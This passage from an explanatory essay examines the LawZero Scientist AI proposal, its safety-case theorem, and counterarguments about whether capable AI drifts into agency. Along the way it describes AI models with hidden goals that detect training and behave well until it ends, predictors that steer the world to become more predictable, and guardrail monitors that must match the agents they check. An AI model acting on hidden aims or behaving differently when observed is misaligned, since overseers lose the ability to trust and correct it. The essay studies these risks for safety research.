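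Bengio and colleagues try to prevent herding through *consequence-invariance*. Training must never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. To state this formally, they consider any way of shuffling possible futures, $\sigma$, that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

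for every such shuffle. For a walker that starts at zero, one shuffle swaps left and right. The predictor's lean to the right at any position must then equal its lean to the left at the mirror-image position, and at zero there can be no lean at all. Herding the walker to 5 breaks this rule because it requires a lean to the right at zero. Herding it to zero doesn't, as Bengio and colleagues concede, because zero is its own mirror image.

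The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, a question they leave for later work. They also require invariance only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will make mistakes that break the symmetry. Invariance doesn't show that a predictor is intelligent, since one that gave the same answer to every question would also be invariant.

### What LawZero has proved

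LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, presented the 2026 paper as a safety case. The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified disaster by more than a set limit, even after it filters out its harmful answers as well as it can.

The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how well they do on the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

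$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The algebra is short, but showing that $C$ and $R$ are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either one in practice.

They argue that $R$ is small because great harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, Scientist AI might have to approve a dangerous reply 100 times for each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000 errors. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) similarly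 said that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

That figure is so low almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. If a single flaw, such as underrating slow psychological harm, made a predictor commit all 10,000 errors, and one predictor in 100 had that flaw, then one in 100 would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training score.

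The case for a small $C$ rests on consequence-invariance. Good chess players are also extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because it rewards good moves. Scientist AI's training would not reward steering the world, so such steering would arise only by chance. This argument is sensible for goals that don't help with anything training rewards. It is weaker for harmful tendencies that accompany something training does reward, and the size of $C$ depends on how common those tendencies are.

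LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement released with the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it limits the share of dangerous predictors without showing that any predictor is accurate. The separate argument for accuracy assumes unlimited data and computing power. The safety case also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent built on top of the predictor.

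So far, LawZero has published a design and a conditional proof, but no working Scientist AI that could be compared with the best language models. The safety case specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

LawZero's list of research includes an experiment that concerns the threat more than the solution. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence. The models could easily tell which sentence was affected, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembled dropout, a technique that some developers use only in training. A model with hidden goals might therefore be able to tell when it was being trained and behave well until training ended.

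### Choosing what to learn

Gwern's main argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent, so a pure predictor will always fall behind. His proof, which he calls trivial, is that an agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only the best possible systems, so it doesn't show how much a particular tool would gain from becoming an agent.

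His examples of useful actions are more persuasive. A system that chooses its own data can learn from far less of it. Suppose a material fails above a certain temperature, which could be any of 1,000 values. An experimenter who uses each result to choose the next test can halve the range every time and find the temperature in about ten tests. Someone who had to choose all the tests in advance would need nearly 1,000. Networks also benefit from choosing their own computations, for instance by using attention to concentrate on the parts of an input that matter most.

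However, these choices don't require a preference about the world. The experimenter testing the material always picks the most informative test and needn't care at which temperature the material fails. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow searches, simulations and other tools under similar conditions. Separate code would organise these tools, and any learned part that selects them would count as successful only if predictions became more accurate.

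Gwern uses "agency" to mean influence, and much of that influence is over the system's own workings. Whether empowerment would count it depends on where one draws the boundary between the system and its environment. Attention is an internal process and adds nothing if the boundary encloses the whole network, but it would count as an action on the environment if the boundary encloses only the last few layers. Ordering a real experiment, however, affects the outside world wherever one draws the boundary.

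Real experiments also bring back the risk that a system trained for long-run accuracy will become more accurate by making the world more predictable. For example, it might recommend policies that keep a market stable because stable markets are easy to forecast. The 2025 proposal is meant to prevent this by training the system on fixed data, so that no prediction can improve the score by changing what happens next. A system that chose its own experiments and learned from the results over many rounds would need a further safeguard, since its choices would affect its later data.

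### Long tasks and the world-model theorem

Another argument is that training on long tasks should favour persistent goals, even if the developers only wanted competence. A system rewarded for finishing a month-long project will do better if it keeps pursuing its goal when something goes wrong. This kind of agency is goal-directedness over time, which Boddy and Joseph's persistence slider is supposed to measure. MEG could also measure it if the observer watched for long enough and considered the right goals.

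This is a good argument about systems trained that way, but it doesn't apply to capability in general. Scientist AI would get no reward for finishing projects, but a person could still use it for a long project by asking a new question at each stage and supplying whatever it needed to answer. That would be slower, and it isn't clear whether such a system could match an agent that had learned from hundreds of its own projects.

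Removing the reward for long tasks also doesn't guarantee that a system has no goals. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. Bengio and colleagues agree that a language model can behave like an agent by imitating people, so their proposal depends on both rewriting the training data and changing the reward.

A result from Richens and colleagues (2025) may seem to tie capability to agency more tightly. *General Agents Contain World Models* proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals.

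The proof relies on the idea that an agent's choices between goals reveal what it expects. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and that an agent must choose between two goals for ten pulls: the door opens more than six times, or it opens six times or fewer. A competent agent chooses "more than six", which has a probability of 0.65. If the dividing line is seven, it chooses "seven or fewer", which has a probability of 0.62. This switch shows that the agent estimates the door's chance of opening at roughly 70 per cent. With enough questions of this kind, one could reconstruct the agent's whole model of the environment without looking inside the agent.

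The theorem shows that agents have world models, but it doesn't show that everything with a world model is an agent. A perfect model of the lever gives the probability that the door will open, but it includes no preference for the door to be open or shut. Turning the model into an agent requires adding a goal, a way of choosing actions and a means of carrying them out.

Most of the measures in earlier sections would not count a world model as agency. Non-trivial informational closure is one exception, but even the controller that copies a clock scores high on it, so a high score is not evidence of a goal. The theorem does suggest that a good predictor already has something every general agent needs, which makes the remaining parts more important.

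### A predictor in a loop

Adding those parts is easy. A short program could do it as follows:

1. Give the predictor a goal and the latest observations.
2. For each available action, ask how likely the goal is if someone takes that action.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe what happens and start again.

This restores the step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out. Bengio and colleagues themselves warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident.

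Suppose the loop steers the mouse from the cheese example, using a predictor that always predicts the cheese's location correctly. The combined system gets the maximum MEG score. If the third line of the program picked an action at random instead, the score would be zero. The predictor gives the same answers in both cases, so the whole system's agency can change while the predictor's capability stays fixed.

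The reverse change, which keeps the goal but makes the predictor often wrong about the cheese, works less neatly because it would lower the combined system's score. The predictor's skill and the program's goal are separate parts, but a behavioural measure of the whole system depends on both.

An agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, but these can be split among different people or systems. A patient may want to get well while a doctor understands the illness and plans the treatment. An executor acts on the goals of someone who has died. AI developers could divide agency in the same way, with the goal written in a file, a predictor in one system and permission to act in another.

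This division lets people read the written goal, test the predictor alone and withdraw the permission to act. But the parts have to pass each other a lot of information, which takes time and loses detail. The planner might also have acquired aims of its own, and then its plans would serve those aims as well as the written goal. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a planner, or at least an adviser, without that risk.

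Once the parts are connected, though, a planner without its own aims offers only limited protection. If the written goal is harmful, a neutral predictor will help achieve it. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask only for facts, not for what an expert would do in their position. Another copy of the system would block questions whose answers were likely to cause harm.

Filtering one answer at a time may not be enough, because small risks can add up. Suppose the filter allows any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.05, and that these effects add. One hundred such answers could raise the log-odds by nearly 5, which multiplies the odds by almost 150. A risk of one in 10,000 would become about one in 70. The 2026 safety case assumes that risks don't accumulate this way and leaves developers to justify that assumption for each use.

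LawZero now wants to build agents. Its July 2026 statement lists agentic extensions among its current research directions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The published theorem covers only the predictor, so it can't support that belief on its own.

### What buyers want

The remaining argument is economic. According to Gwern, people want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about a route. Tools also keep a person in the process, which slows it down. If a human check takes half the time of each trade, a trading program can never become more than twice as fast, however much its developers improve everything else.

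The person may eventually make the results worse. Gwern describes how strong players in "advanced chess" at first chose most of the moves themselves and used a program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Yudkowsky had made a related objection to Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool. He argued that most software acts without user approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture, but that people notice the exceptions.

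Recent figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*, that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch attributes much of the growth to newer chips and expects it to slow. The estimate is better evidence of how many agents the world could run than of demand for them, because the same chips can do other work. The rise in lightly supervised AI research at Anthropic is more direct evidence that organisations hand over control when they can, though it comes from one company.

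Here agency means permission to act without supervision, which would be visible both from inspecting the code and from the user's role. The economic argument shows that someone will probably turn a capable system into an agent, not that a capable system has to be one. Karnofsky accepted that people might do this in a race for power, and said the remedy was security measures to stop them. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI without agents.

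That hope looks optimistic while agents are selling well. Buyers would have to change less if Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, because they could keep their agents and add a predictor that blocks dangerous actions. But Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. LawZero would then have to keep up with the leading AI companies, and Wiblin reports that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter.
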